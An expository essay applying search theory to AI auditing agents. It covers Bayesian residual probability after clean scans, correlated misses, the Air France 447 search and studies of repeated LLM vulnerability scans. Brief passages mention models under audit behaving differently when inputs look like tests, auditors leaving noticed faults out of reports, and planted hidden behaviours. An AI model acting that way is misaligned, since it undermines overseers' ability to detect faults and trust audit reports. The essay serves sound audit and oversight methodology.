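# When an AI auditing agent should conclude that its search has found everything

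## What a search that finds nothing shows

An AI auditing agent is a language model, equipped with tools and a budget, that examines a code base, another model or a set of logs and reports the faults it finds. Eventually it has read what it chose to read, its latest pass has found nothing new, and it must report. The agent in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), for example, receives a package written in Rust at a fixed revision and, if the user wishes, the kinds of defect in scope and a limit on dollars and time. It then plans its own reading and may hand parts of the work to subagents. Its report lists the defects it found, but it is harder to judge how much a reader may conclude about defects it did not find.

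An audit can find nothing wrong with a program that is still incomplete. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used AI agents to write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their documentation, and a separate agent to audit each program against that documentation. The audit returned ACCEPT when it found no missing feature and no departure from the specification. The new version of make, a program that builds other software from source code, passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audit rounds, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered the gaps when they tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and closing them took about another week. The new version of grep, a text-search utility, lacked an option described in the manual, and four audit rounds missed this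 before a later one caught it. Shafique and colleagues concluded that an ACCEPT verdict is not strong evidence that a program is complete.

Search theory can be used to calculate how strongly a search that finds nothing suggests that there is nothing left to find. It is a branch of operations research, the mathematics of planning operations, and was first developed to find submarines.

### Where the theory came from

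During the Second World War, the US Navy needed to use ships and planes efficiently to hunt enemy submarines. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, traces the field to a May 1942 report on submarine search, the first from the Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which Morse directed. The mathematician Bernard Koopman, a member of the group, compiled its studies in a confidential volume in 1946 and later reworked the material into three published papers, ending with Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*.

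The standard modern treatment of search theory, Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975), grew out of the 1968 search for the sunken submarine Scorpion. Stone, an analyst, spent seven weeks at sea advising on where to look. The sensors were poor, but in October the team found the wreck within 200 yards of the likeliest cell on a probability map that his colleague Henry Richardson had prepared. According to INFORMS's *Search Theory Search research*, a Navy research contract and about ten years of support followed, during which Stone wrote the book. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) recommends the book as the modern account of the field.

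### The vocabulary

A *target* is whatever the audit looks for, such as a bug, a vulnerability, a hidden behaviour of a model, or an incident in a log. Counting targets requires a rule, because a write-up may cover several bugs or repeat one already reported. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* counts everything that one coherent fix removes as a single defect.

The *detector* is the whole search system, made up of the model, its prompt, its tools, its way of dividing the work and its budget, so the same model with half the budget is a different detector. A *scan* is one run of a detector over the thing being audited, and a *clean scan* is one that reports nothing new.

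The *prior* is the probability, before the search, that a target exists or lies in a given place. If there may be many targets, the prior is a distribution over their number. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a search detects a target that is there. Search theorists call it the probability of detection. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, gives the example of an aircraft looking for an eight-person life raft in clear daylight. Flying at 500 feet and 120 knots, on tracks three nautical miles apart, the aircraft might have a 75% chance of spotting the raft. That chance would change with a smaller raft or a rougher sea. The 75% assumes that the raft is in the area, so the planner multiplies it by the probability that the raft is there to get the search's chance of success.

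*Effort* is what the searcher puts into a place, measured in hours, money, tokens or scans. More effort raises sensitivity, but each addition raises it by less. For a search whose paths fall at random over an area A, Morse derives a detection probability of 1 − e^(−E/A), where E is the area effectively swept. Sweeping an area equal to A gives a 63% chance of detection, and doubling the effort gives 86%. How best to divide effort among several places is a separate problem, which the search for Air France Flight 447 illustrates.

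*Recall* is the share of all targets that the search has found. *Residual probability* is the probability that a target remains, given what the search has and has not found.

### Bayes' rule for a clean scan

Take the simplest case, a single possible target with prior p and a detector with sensitivity d that raises no false alarms. A clean scan can come about in two ways. Either there is no target, which has probability 1 − p, or there is one and the scan misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd. The residual probability is the share of that total in which the target exists:

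residual probability = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8, the result is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. With the same prior and a sensitivity of 0.3 it is 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. The weaker detector has hardly moved the estimate from where it began. The prior matters as much as the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity of the scan | Prior 5% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
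| 0.3 | 4% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 17% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 5% | 31% |

Large, new programs in unsafe languages are often almost certain to contain a bug. If a very good detector scans such a program and finds nothing, there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that it contains one.

The U.S. Coast Guard guide leaves out the division by 1 − pd. It only multiplies an area's probability by 1 − d, so an area with a 60% chance of holding the object, searched with a 75% chance of detection, drops to 15%. That 15% is the chance, before the search, that the object is there and the searchers will miss it. Once they have found nothing, the chance that it is there is 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. Leaving out the division doesn't change how areas rank against each other, since the same divisor applies to all of them, but it understates the remaining probability.

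The divisor also reflects a difference between searching for a shipwreck and searching for a bug. A lost ship is certainly somewhere, so failed searches only shift probability from the places searched to the places not searched. A bug may not exist, so a clean scan shifts some probability to there being no bug. How much it shifts depends on d, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

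### How well anyone knows the sensitivity

Classical results take the sensitivity as given. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, explicitly assumes that the detection function comes correctly from physical laws or reliably from repeated testing. No physical law gives the probability that a language model notices a missing bounds check, so it has to be estimated by testing, for instance on *planted targets*, which are faults inserted on purpose. Morse advised measuring such parameters under operational conditions instead of using laboratory values. The same advice applies to auditing agents, because a detector that catches 80% of the planted bugs in short exercises may do much worse in a program of 15,000 lines.

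A search that finds nothing is also harder to interpret when the audit follows other checks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which models audits of AI agents, points out that any fault reaching the audit is one that the audited agent has already missed. The relevant sensitivity is therefore the auditor's chance of catching faults that the first reviewer missed, which can be far below its average for all faults if both tend to overlook the same things. The paper also models catching a fault separately from reporting it, with the probability of a report set at 0.6, 0.9 or 1.0 depending on how independent the auditor is. These values are assumptions, but the distinction is sound because the reader doesn't learn of a fault that the auditor noticed and left out of its report.

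Repeating a search helps less than it seems to when the repeats tend to miss the same targets, a problem called *correlated misses*. If two searches are independent, their chances of missing multiply, so sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.7 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.88. For a detector that catches 30% of targets per scan, and a 50% prior probability that a target is present, five clean scans would lower that probability to 14% if every scan had an independent 30% chance of catching any target. If each scan instead has a 60% chance of catching a target from one half of the possible targets and no chance of catching one from the other half, the average is still 30%, but five clean scans lower the probability only to 34%, and no number of further scans will bring it below 33%. Each clean scan therefore lowers the probability by less than the one before.

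In *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, Richardson and Belkin (1972) studied searches at sea with a sensor whose capability is fixed but unknown. They updated their estimates of both that capability and the target's location. The same reasoning applies to an auditor. A run of clean scans is evidence that the code is sound, but also that the detector can't find whatever flaws are there.

### One target, or all of them

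So far the question has been whether there is a target at all. An agent that has already reported four bugs must instead decide whether it has found them all, and a yes is much harder to justify. Suppose a program has ten bugs and a search catches each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Its expected recall is 80%, but the chance that it finds all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. To raise that chance to 95%, the search would have to catch each bug with a probability of about 99.5%.

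Finding a bug also changes how many more an auditor should expect. In less, a program for paging through text, a security audit run by Shafique and colleagues found a file-descriptor leak, meaning that the program fails to release a file it has opened. The next round found three more paths with the same fault, and another turned up two rounds after that. A bug often comes from a habit of whoever wrote the code, human or machine, and the same habit has probably produced others. After fixing a bug, an agent may therefore need to raise its estimate of how many remain rather than lower it by one. Auditors can estimate how many targets are left from the overlap between repeated audits, though this method relies on assumptions about independence.

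### Stopping and claiming completeness

An agent at the end of its search decides whether to stop and whether to make a *completeness claim*, a statement that nothing of a stated kind remains within a stated scope. These two decisions are easy to confuse.

The agent should stop when the chance that the next scan finds something, multiplied by the value of a find, is below the cost of the scan. That chance is the residual probability times the sensitivity. Suppose the two detectors discussed earlier start with a prior of 0.5 and each detector's scans are independent. After one clean scan with the strong detector, the residual probability is 17% and a second scan has a 13% chance of finding something. With the weak detector, the figures are 41% and 12%. The case for stopping is almost the same for both, but there is much less reason to say that nothing is left after using the weak detector,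 because its next scan is unpromising mainly in that it would probably miss the target again.

An agent may have a good reason to stop searching, such as running out of money, that gives it no reason to claim it has found everything.

An agent that claims its search was complete has to state both what it searched and what kind of target it searched for. A clean scan is evidence only about the revision, files and build configuration that the detector examined. *Bounded Loops* (2026) illustrates the second requirement with an example from software that controls AI agents. The software's developers had measured their checks by planting defects with automatic operators, which make small changes to the work that an agent produces. They then gave two commercial coding agents the same brief, in separate copies of the code. The agents' findings included three defects in which a check took its answer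 from the thing it was supposed to check. In one, a test of a platform's installation policy used a stand-in written to agree with it. The developers had spent the preceding weeks studying this class of defect. No operator could have produced such defects, so a perfect score on the planted ones would not have supported any claim about them.

Without the third element, the sensitivity, a reader cannot tell a thorough search from a cursory one. An auditor should report the sensitivity together with the effort spent on the search. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) makes this point formally, arguing that the hypothesis that an auditor will eventually uncover a failure is testable only with a budget, since otherwise one would have to wait forever.

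*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, gives an example of a properly limited claim about the chance that a fresh run of an agent recovers a result by some admissible route. If that chance were 5% or more per run, 90 independent runs would all fail less than 1% of the time, so 90 failures support the claim that the chance is below 5%. The protocol used 96 runs, but a route that works in 1% of runs would still have a 38% chance of never appearing in them. The data therefore support a chance below 5% per run but are far from showing that recovery is impossible. A comparable statement for a code audit would name the revision, say that three scans found no memory-safety bug beyond those listed, and give the share of planted memory-safety bugs that three such scans catch.

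### How an AI audit differs from a sea search

An audit differs from the search for a lost submarine, which is a single object that lies still. A code base may hold no bugs or hundreds, and nobody knows the number beforehand. Morse allowed for several targets at once, such as multiple failures in a piece of equipment, but in 1986 Richardson still listed multiple and false targets among the unsolved problems. Audits have false targets too. One audit round on grep reported correct behaviour as a defect, an agent changed it, and the next round had to reverse the change. A model is also a less consistent detector than sonar, because two scans by the same model with the same settings can follow different paths through the code. This is one reason *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not treat a single clean pass as a true fixed point, a state that further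 passes would leave unchanged. Some targets also respond to the search, such as the infiltrators Morse discussed, who learn where a patrol is thin and cross there. He thought the theory of such evaders was only beginning. Bugs in code do not evade a search, but a model under audit may behave differently when its inputs look like a test, and a sensitivity measured on targets that do not react will then overstate the chance of catching it.

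## The search for Air France Flight 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. Ships and aircraft took almost six days to find the first floating debris, and three underwater searches over the following year found no wreckage. In July 2010 the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, asked the American firm Metron to map how likely the wreck was to lie in each part of the ocean floor, given all the evidence about the crash and all the failed searches. Metron's chief scientist, Lawrence Stone, had written *Theory of Optimal Search*. A fourth search began near the middle of the map in March 2011 and found the wreck after about a week. Stone, Keller and colleagues explain how they made the map in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

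The wreck lay in an area that searchers had already covered in June 2009, with equipment they trusted, and where they had heard nothing.

### Drawing the map

The aircraft transmitted its position every ten minutes. Its other automatic messages stopped about four minutes after the last position report, so the BEA reasoned that it had come down within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of its last known position. A circle of that radius covers more than 17,000 square kilometres, according to the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012).

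Within the circle, the analysts built their prior from three distributions. The first was uniform, so every spot was equally likely. The second came from nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft had hit the ground or sea within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began, so the analysts used a bell-shaped distribution around the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles. For the third, they used estimates of wind and current to trace the drift of bodies from where ships had recovered them back to possible crash sites. The first two distributions each got a weight of 0.35, and the third got 0.30 because the currents were so uncertain.

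The weights were judgements reached in discussion with the BEA, since nobody can repeat the crash to measure how often the aircraft lands in each place. They matter a good deal because the uniform distribution puts only 6% of its probability within 10 nautical miles of the last known position, while the one based on past accidents puts 54% there.

The analysts drew 75,000 equally weighted points from the combined distribution, each a possible position of the wreck. They later decided that they had combined the distributions incorrectly. The drift calculation was evidence about the crash site, so they should have averaged the first two distributions and multiplied the result by the third. Averaging all three let a place keep most of its probability even if the drift evidence nearly ruled it out.

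### What the failed searches did to the map

After each failed search, the analysts used Bayes' rule to update the weights of 75,000 points. They multiplied each point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one.

The analysts began with the six days in which aircraft and ships had found no debris. The piece of galley that turned up on the sixth day was about as large as a four-man raft, and US Coast Guard tables give the chance of spotting such a raft from the air. By those tables, such a long failure was improbable, so the analysts assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Even a point that the aircraft had apparently covered perfectly therefore kept at least 70% of its weight before rescaling.

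The first underwater search used sound to try to locate the two flight recorders. Each recorder carried a beacon that emits sound pulses in water, with a battery expected to last about 40 days. Two ships towed hydrophones, or underwater microphones, along lines that passed within 1,730 metres of every point in the region. The analysts calculated at least a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon at that distance. They capped the probability at 0.9 for every sensor because estimates from manufacturers and operators had proved optimistic in past searches.

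A hydrophone cannot detect a dead beacon, however, and the analysts gave each beacon only a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that they would survive or fail as a pair, it was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The analysts counted the second case three times as heavily as the first and got a sensitivity of 0.77. A point within range of the hydrophones therefore kept 23% of its weight.

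Two sonar searches followed. In August 2009 a French research ship covered 1,230 square kilometres south of the last known position. In April and May 2010 two teams covered about 6,300 square kilometres, starting in a rectangle to the north and west. Oceanographers had derived the rectangle from drift calculations and gave it a 95% chance of containing the wreck. The analysts assigned both sonar searches a sensitivity of 0.9. In an earlier conference paper, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2011), in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, they used figures as low as 0.1 for ridges where sonar works badly. That paper also gives the chance that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by the end of each phase:

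| Search | Sensitivity where it looked | Cumulative chance of finding the wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Beacons, June–July 2009 | 0.77, halved after the beacons' rated 30 days | 41% |
| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Sonar, April–May 2010 | mostly 0.9 | 58% |

The August search raised the total by only four points. Given that the beacon search had failed, the August search had about a 7% chance of success, because its sonar was sensitive but covered an area where the wreck was unlikely to be. On the same map, the 2010 search had about a 24% chance, far below the 95% that the oceanographers gave for their rectangle alone. Drift calculations were a weak guide in these waters. The first estimates, in 2009, had differed by around 100 km, and buoys dropped in the area in June 2010 showed that the currents were turbulent. The BEA concluded that results from such calculations should be treated with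 caution.

### The silent beacons

The area around the last known position remained fairly likely to hold the wreckage, even with all the failed searches included. *In Search of AF 447* (Stone, 2011) reports that data from past crashes showed the beacons to be highly reliable, and that both were very unlikely to fail. The analysts still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming both had failed, which meant leaving out the beacon search.

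This cut the chance that the searches to date would have found the wreck from 58% to 29%. A place that the hydrophones had covered once and sonar had not covered had about 0.55 times its original probability on the first map and 1.4 times on the second.

In 2011, robot submarines carrying sonar searched outward from the centre of the circle. They found the wreck 3,900 metres down, about 6.5 nautical miles north-northeast of the last known position, in a high-probability part of the second map. The BEA later reconstructed the hydrophones' path and estimated that one had come within about 2,350 metres of the voice recorder's beacon on 22 June 2009 and 2,000 metres the next day. The beacons' maximum range was 2,000 to 3,000 metres.

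It is still uncertain why nobody heard the two beacons. The recovery team found only one of them. Stone and colleagues report that it produced no signal when connected to a charged battery, which they took as a sign that the crash had damaged both. The BEA calls the examination inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the accident and could not establish how well the beacon worked just after the crash. Nobody had recorded the raw sound from the hydrophones either, so investigators could not check it for a faint signal that the operators might have missed.

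Misplaced trust in the beacon search delayed the discovery of the wreck. A circle with a radius of 6.5 nautical miles around the last known position covers about 455 square kilometres, and one of the robot submarines can search roughly 100 square kilometres a day, so sonar could have covered the circle in less than a week. Instead, the BEA sent the August 2009 sonar to an area that the hydrophones had not reached, and the 2010 teams followed the drift calculations. When the BEA rated how reliably the beacon search had covered each area, it assumed that the beacons worked. It therefore overrated the search's sensitivity and assigned too little probability to the area where the wreck lay.

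Stone and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location jointly. Before the search, they gave a 16% chance that both beacons were dead. The beacon search had a 41% chance of success, so when searchers heard nothing, the 16% should have risen to about 27%. A joint calculation would also have treated repeated passes differently. Under the paper's method, each pass within range cut a point's weight to 23% of its previous value, so two passes would cut it to 5% of its original value. But the misses are correlated, because dead beacons are silent on every pass. With a 16% chance that both were dead, no number of passes should have cut the weight below 16% of its original value. Both passes near the wreck were apparently within the 1,730-metre range.

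The Atlantic searchers looked in the wrong places because they overestimated the sensitivity of an earlier search. In an audit, where the target may not exist, the same mistake can lead an agent to stop searching altogether. Suppose a module has a 70% chance of containing a bug, and the agent will run another scan only if it has at least a 5% chance of finding something. If the agent believes that each scan independently has a sensitivity of 0.9, then after two clean scans it calculates a 2% chance that the bug is there and stops. If the true sensitivity is 0.3, that chance is 53%, and a third scan would have had a 16% chance of finding the bug.

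The 2011 success is a single case, and the account of it comes from the analysts who made the map. They say that failing to use their approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. A simpler plan, to search outward from the last known position with sonar and ignore the beacon result, would have found the wreck about as fast. In a published discussion of the paper, the statistician A. H. Welsh warned that Bayesian analysis must be used carefully. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agreed, but argued that the search required subjective judgements and that only a Bayesian analysis could incorporate them.

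### Dividing effort between places

Metron supplied the map, and the BEA decided how to search it. Search theory also has an answer to that second problem, which Koopman (1957) treated as an extension of his earlier work on distributing effort. It starts with a detection function, which gives the probability of finding a target in a place after spending effort z there. Koopman's is exponential, like Morse's formula for random search paths:

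b(z) = 1 − e^(−αz)

The constant α measures how quickly effort in that place raises the chance of finding a target there. The formula follows from assuming that each small, equal addition of effort has the same chance of finding a target that is present but not yet found, however much effort came before. Each addition therefore reduces the remaining chance of a miss by the same fraction. The assumption fails when misses are correlated. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential form fairly realistic for many military uses but unsuitable for others, and extended the theory to other detection functions.

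If a place holds the target with probability p, searching it with effort z adds p × b(z) to the total chance of detection. The marginal return is the amount that a little more effort would add. For the exponential function it is pαe^(−αz), which falls as effort accumulates. If one place has a higher marginal return than another, moving some effort to it from the other raises the total. The best division therefore gives every searched place the same marginal return, and any unsearched place would have a lower one even for its first bit of effort. An auditing agent dividing tokens among files has the same problem, as the Firefox case will show.

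*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) sets out the rule's conditions. Zero effort must give zero chance of detection, the marginal return must be positive and fall continuously as effort grows, and cost must be proportional to effort. If the first hour of searching a place adds almost nothing to the chance of detection and the second adds a lot, the rule can wrongly skip that place.

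Suppose a target is in one of two equal areas, with probability 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and α is 1 in both. The searcher has two units of effort. Marginal returns are equal when 0.7e^(−z₁) = 0.3e^(−z₂), so the first area should get ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more units than the second, which gives 1.42 units for the first and 0.58 for the second.

| Effort in first and second area | Chance of detection | If the target is in the first | If it is in the second |
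|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.605 | 0.865 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 1.42 and 0.58 | 0.663 | 0.759 | 0.438 |

Putting all the effort into the likelier area is worse than ignoring the prior and splitting the effort evenly. The best plan is to put the first 0.85 units into the likelier area, at which point the marginal returns in the two areas are equal, and then divide the rest evenly. The searcher doesn't need to know the budget in advance, because this plan makes the best use of whatever effort has gone in so far.

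If both units find nothing, the two areas are equally likely to hold the target. From then on, each further unit has a 39% chance of finding it, however many have failed, as long as the target certainly exists and the detection function is right. In an audit, the target may not exist. If the chance that it existed was even before the search, the third unit has a 10% chance of finding it and the fourth has 7%. Failure makes further search less worthwhile only because it makes it less likely that the target exists.

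### One look at a time

Often a searcher cannot divide effort finely and has to choose where to look next. The mathematician David Blackwell solved this version of the problem. For each place, the searcher multiplies the current probability that the target is there by the sensitivity of one look, then divides by the effort the look takes. The searcher looks where the result is highest and, if the look fails, updates the probabilities and calculates again.

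The most likely place is not always the best one to search first. Suppose one place has a 0.7 probability of holding the target, and a look there takes 1 unit of effort and has a sensitivity of 0.5. A second place has a probability of 0.3, but a look takes only 0.5 units and has a sensitivity of 0.9. Multiplying probability by sensitivity and dividing by effort gives the first place a score of 0.35 and the second 0.54, so the searcher should start with the second. If that look fails, the second place's score drops far below the first's, and the searcher should switch.

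This rule minimises the expected effort of finding a single target that stays still. It assumes that the searcher knows the sensitivities and the effort each look takes, that these do not change, and that repeated looks in the same place miss independently. It also assumes that switching between places takes no effort, but in the Atlantic a ship towing a hydrophone needed about five hours to turn round after a nine-hour pass, so the BEA preferred long lines. Finally, it assumes that the prior does not depend on how the searcher will search. It may depend on this when an opponent places the target, as happens in audits of models with planted hidden behaviours.

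### When the map is wrong

The 0.663 in the two-area example is an average over the searcher's own prior. The target is in one area or the other, so the true chance of detection is either 0.759 or 0.438, depending only on how much effort went to the right area. Hong proves that, under mild conditions, for any prior and its optimal plan, there is another prior whose optimal plan has a higher true chance of detection at every moment. In the example, if the target is in the first area, a searcher who had given that area a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.7 would have put 1.69 units of effort there and had a 0.816 chance of finding it.

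The proof does not show how to find the better prior, since that depends on where the target is. Hong considers maximising the true chance of detection an unsolved problem. In practice, the result means that the detection probability calculated for an optimal plan, such as 66%, describes the search only if the prior is sound.

A bad prior can also make the optimal plan worse than splitting the search evenly. Suppose the target were in the first area in only 30% of searches like the one in the example. The plan based on a 70% probability would then succeed in 53% of those searches, compared with 63% for an even split. It beats the even split only if the target is in the first area more than about 60% of the time.

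The worst error is to leave the true location off the map, because a plan that assigns no search effort there cannot succeed. One example, according to Hong, is the first model used in the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in March 2014. *Markov-chain-inspired search for MH370* (2019) recounts that Australian authorities halted a later search in January 2017, after covering more than 120,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean without finding the aircraft. They could not tell from that result alone whether the sonar had missed the wreck or the wreck lay outside the area.

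The uniform distribution gave some protection against this error in the Flight 447 search, because every place inside the circle started with a probability above zero. An auditor can similarly reserve part of its prior for files and kinds of fault not on its list.

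## Repeated AI scans for fifty known vulnerabilities

A language model that audits code misses some flaws on every scan, however many times it runs. It finds others on one scan and misses them on the next, even when the code and the prompt are the same. An auditor whose first scan was clean therefore has a reason to scan again, but it also needs an estimate of how much a second or fifth clean scan should raise its confidence that the code has no flaws.

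*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much detection varies. The study used 50 CVEs, which are publicly disclosed vulnerabilities with catalogue numbers, so the researchers knew in advance what a scan should find. They ran each of 50 language models ten times on each CVE, for a total of 25,000 trials. The strongest model would find an average of 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities in a single pass.

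The researchers analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the test-takers and the CVEs are the questions. The researchers used a version with three dimensions, so a model can be good at finding one sort of flaw and poor at another. The method gives a predicted detection rate for each pair of model and CVE. The researchers then fitted a beta-binomial distribution to the number of detections in ten runs. A binomial distribution would treat the runs as ten tosses of a coin with the predicted rate, whereas a beta-binomial allows the true rate for a pair to differ from the prediction. The true rate is assumed to follow a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1.

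The parameter κ describes how widely the true detection rates scatter around the theory's predictions, and the researchers estimated it at about 6.8. In the usual notation, κ is the sum of the Beta distribution's two parameters, α and β, and a smaller κ means more scatter. If it has that meaning here, then when the theory predicts a 50% detection rate, the true rate typically lies between about 32% and 68%. The number of detections in ten runs then has just over twice the variance that a binomial distribution would give it, an excess that statisticians call overdispersion.

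The study also calculated the cost of repeating scans to get at least an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 CVEs. Rerunning the strongest single-pass model until it met that goal cost $41, while a portfolio of cheap models met it for less than $1.

### Why correlated misses matter

Suppose a detector's sensitivity s differs between targets and follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). Scans of any one target are independent, but the auditor doesn't know whether its target is an easy one or a hard one. The chance that n scans all miss is then the average of (1 − s)^n over the distribution, which works out as a product of n fractions:

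P(n misses) = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+n−1)/(α+β+n−1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next scan misses, given that all the earlier ones did. The fractions grow towards 1 because every miss makes it more likely that the target is a hard one. The correlation between any two scans of a target is 1/(α + β + 1). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this formula and applies the same distribution to repeated answers from a language model.

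With α and β both 0.5, the distribution is U-shaped, so a scan nearly always finds some targets and nearly always misses others, with fewer in between. The average sensitivity is 0.5, and so is the correlation. Five scans all miss with probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.83 × 0.875 × 0.9, or about 0.25. If every scan had an independent 50% chance of finding any target, the figure would be 0.5^5, or about 0.03. From a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives these residual probabilities:

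| Clean scans | Independent scans | Sensitivity varies as Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 11% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 5% |

A single clean scan is equally strong evidence in both columns, because only the average sensitivity matters. The columns diverge quickly with more scans. For large n, the chance that n scans all miss is close to 1/√(πn) under the Beta distribution, so halving that chance takes four times as many scans. A detector with an average sensitivity of 0.5 would meet the study's goal of finding 45 of 50 CVEs in four scans if the scans were independent, but would need about 50 scans if its sensitivity varied as Beta(0.5, 0.5).

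With the same average and a κ of 6.8, five scans would all miss with probability 0.08, which is much closer to the figure for independent scans. But that κ describes only the variation left after adjusting for each CVE's difficulty and each model's ability. Someone auditing new code doesn't know how hard the undiscovered flaws are, so for them the differences in difficulty add to the correlation between scans.

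### What the choice of vulnerabilities does to the result

The researchers deliberately chose CVEs that models sometimes found and sometimes missed. This suits a study of variation between runs, but it excludes flaws that every scan finds and flaws that no scan finds. The figure of 26.7 out of 50 therefore does not estimate the share of flaws the model would find in an ordinary code base.

The selection also makes repetition look more useful than it is. In the earlier U-shaped distribution, discarding every target that a scan finds less than 10% or more than 90% of the time removes about two-fifths of the targets. The average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the chance that five scans all miss falls from 25% to 12%. An auditor who applied the 12% figure to unselected code would put the residual probability after five clean scans at 11%, when it was 20%.

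In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small models four passes each at 95 CVEs in projects such as OpenSSL and curl. An AI analyser built by their company, AISLE, had found all 95. The researchers did not select the CVEs for varying detection, so the results show how common the extremes are. In the runs where a model first wrote a security briefing on the code, every model found the same 21 CVEs at least once, and 11 went undetected by all ten models. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C.

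Over all the runs, with and without the briefing, four passes by one model found an average of 53% of the CVEs. A single pass found about 68% as many as four did, or roughly 36% of the total. Four independent passes with a sensitivity of 36% would have found 83%. A Beta distribution that reproduces both the 36% and the 53% has parameters of about 0.23 and 0.41 and a correlation of about 0.6. This rough fit pools ten models, but it suggests that Beta(0.5, 0.5) isn't too pessimistic. The benchmark probably also overstates the benefit of repeated scans, since an AI tool had already found every one of its targets and the scanner received the files that contained them.

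Repeated runs on programming problems show a similar pattern. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, compared with the 49% expected if pass rates followed a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. The median correlation between runs was 0.74. The exact figures do not carry over to audits, because the models were writing code rather than finding flaws in it and ran at a low temperature, which makes output less random.

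Repeated scans can make the same error. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) ran six models three times with each of five prompts on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. All 90 runs on one plugin missed its vulnerability. The plugin escaped special characters in a visitor's input to make it safe, then altered the escaped text in a way that let an attacker insert a script. In the reasoning logs, models that examined the relevant line concluded that the escaping prevented the attack. The flaw also depended on a setting that is off by default, which may have led models to disregard that part of the code. Another scan of the same kind would probably have added very little.

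Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in that study, gave the same result on all three runs in 95% of cases. It also had the most cases in which all three runs missed the flaw. A rule that counts clean passes can therefore favour a detector that repeats the same mistakes.

Changing the model weakens the correlation. In HoF-Bench, one pass from each of four leading models found an expected 68 CVEs, compared with 65 for four passes by the best single model. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, while the best model's four passes cost $128. That saving of about half is much smaller than the factor of more than 40 in *Silent Failures*. The two studies had different goals and used different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the selection of CVEs probably explains part of the gap. A portfolio of inexpensive models gains most when at least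 one of them can find each flaw, and flaws that none of them can find add nothing to its score. Such flaws also exist outside the WordPress case. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports a set of code samples that every model it tested got wrong, including one trained specially for security work.

### Search with a right to stop

A searcher can use Koopman's and Blackwell's rules to decide where to spend the next unit of effort, but not when to give up. According to *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (Iida, 1984), Milton Chew was the first to study when to give up, and Sheldon Ross later generalized the problem.

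*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) describes a search for an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each look in a box has a cost and may miss the object. The searcher earns a reward for finding it and may stop at any time. Chew's version replaces the reward with a penalty for stopping empty-handed, which Ross showed to be equivalent. Chew also allowed for a place that the searcher cannot search, which in an audit can stand for the possibility that there is no flaw to find. Ross proved that the searcher should never stop if the object is certainly in one of the boxes and the rewards are large enough compared with the costs, but an auditor must stop eventually if there may be no flaw to find.

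The basic rule, to keep scanning only while the next scan is worth its cost, looks one step ahead:

residual probability × sensitivity of the next scan × loss avoided > cost of the scan

Sensitivity here means the chance that the next scan finds a vulnerability that all earlier scans missed. Under the Beta distribution, it is α/(α + β + n) after n misses. When α and β are both 0.5, it falls from 50% before any scans to 25% after one miss and 17% after two.

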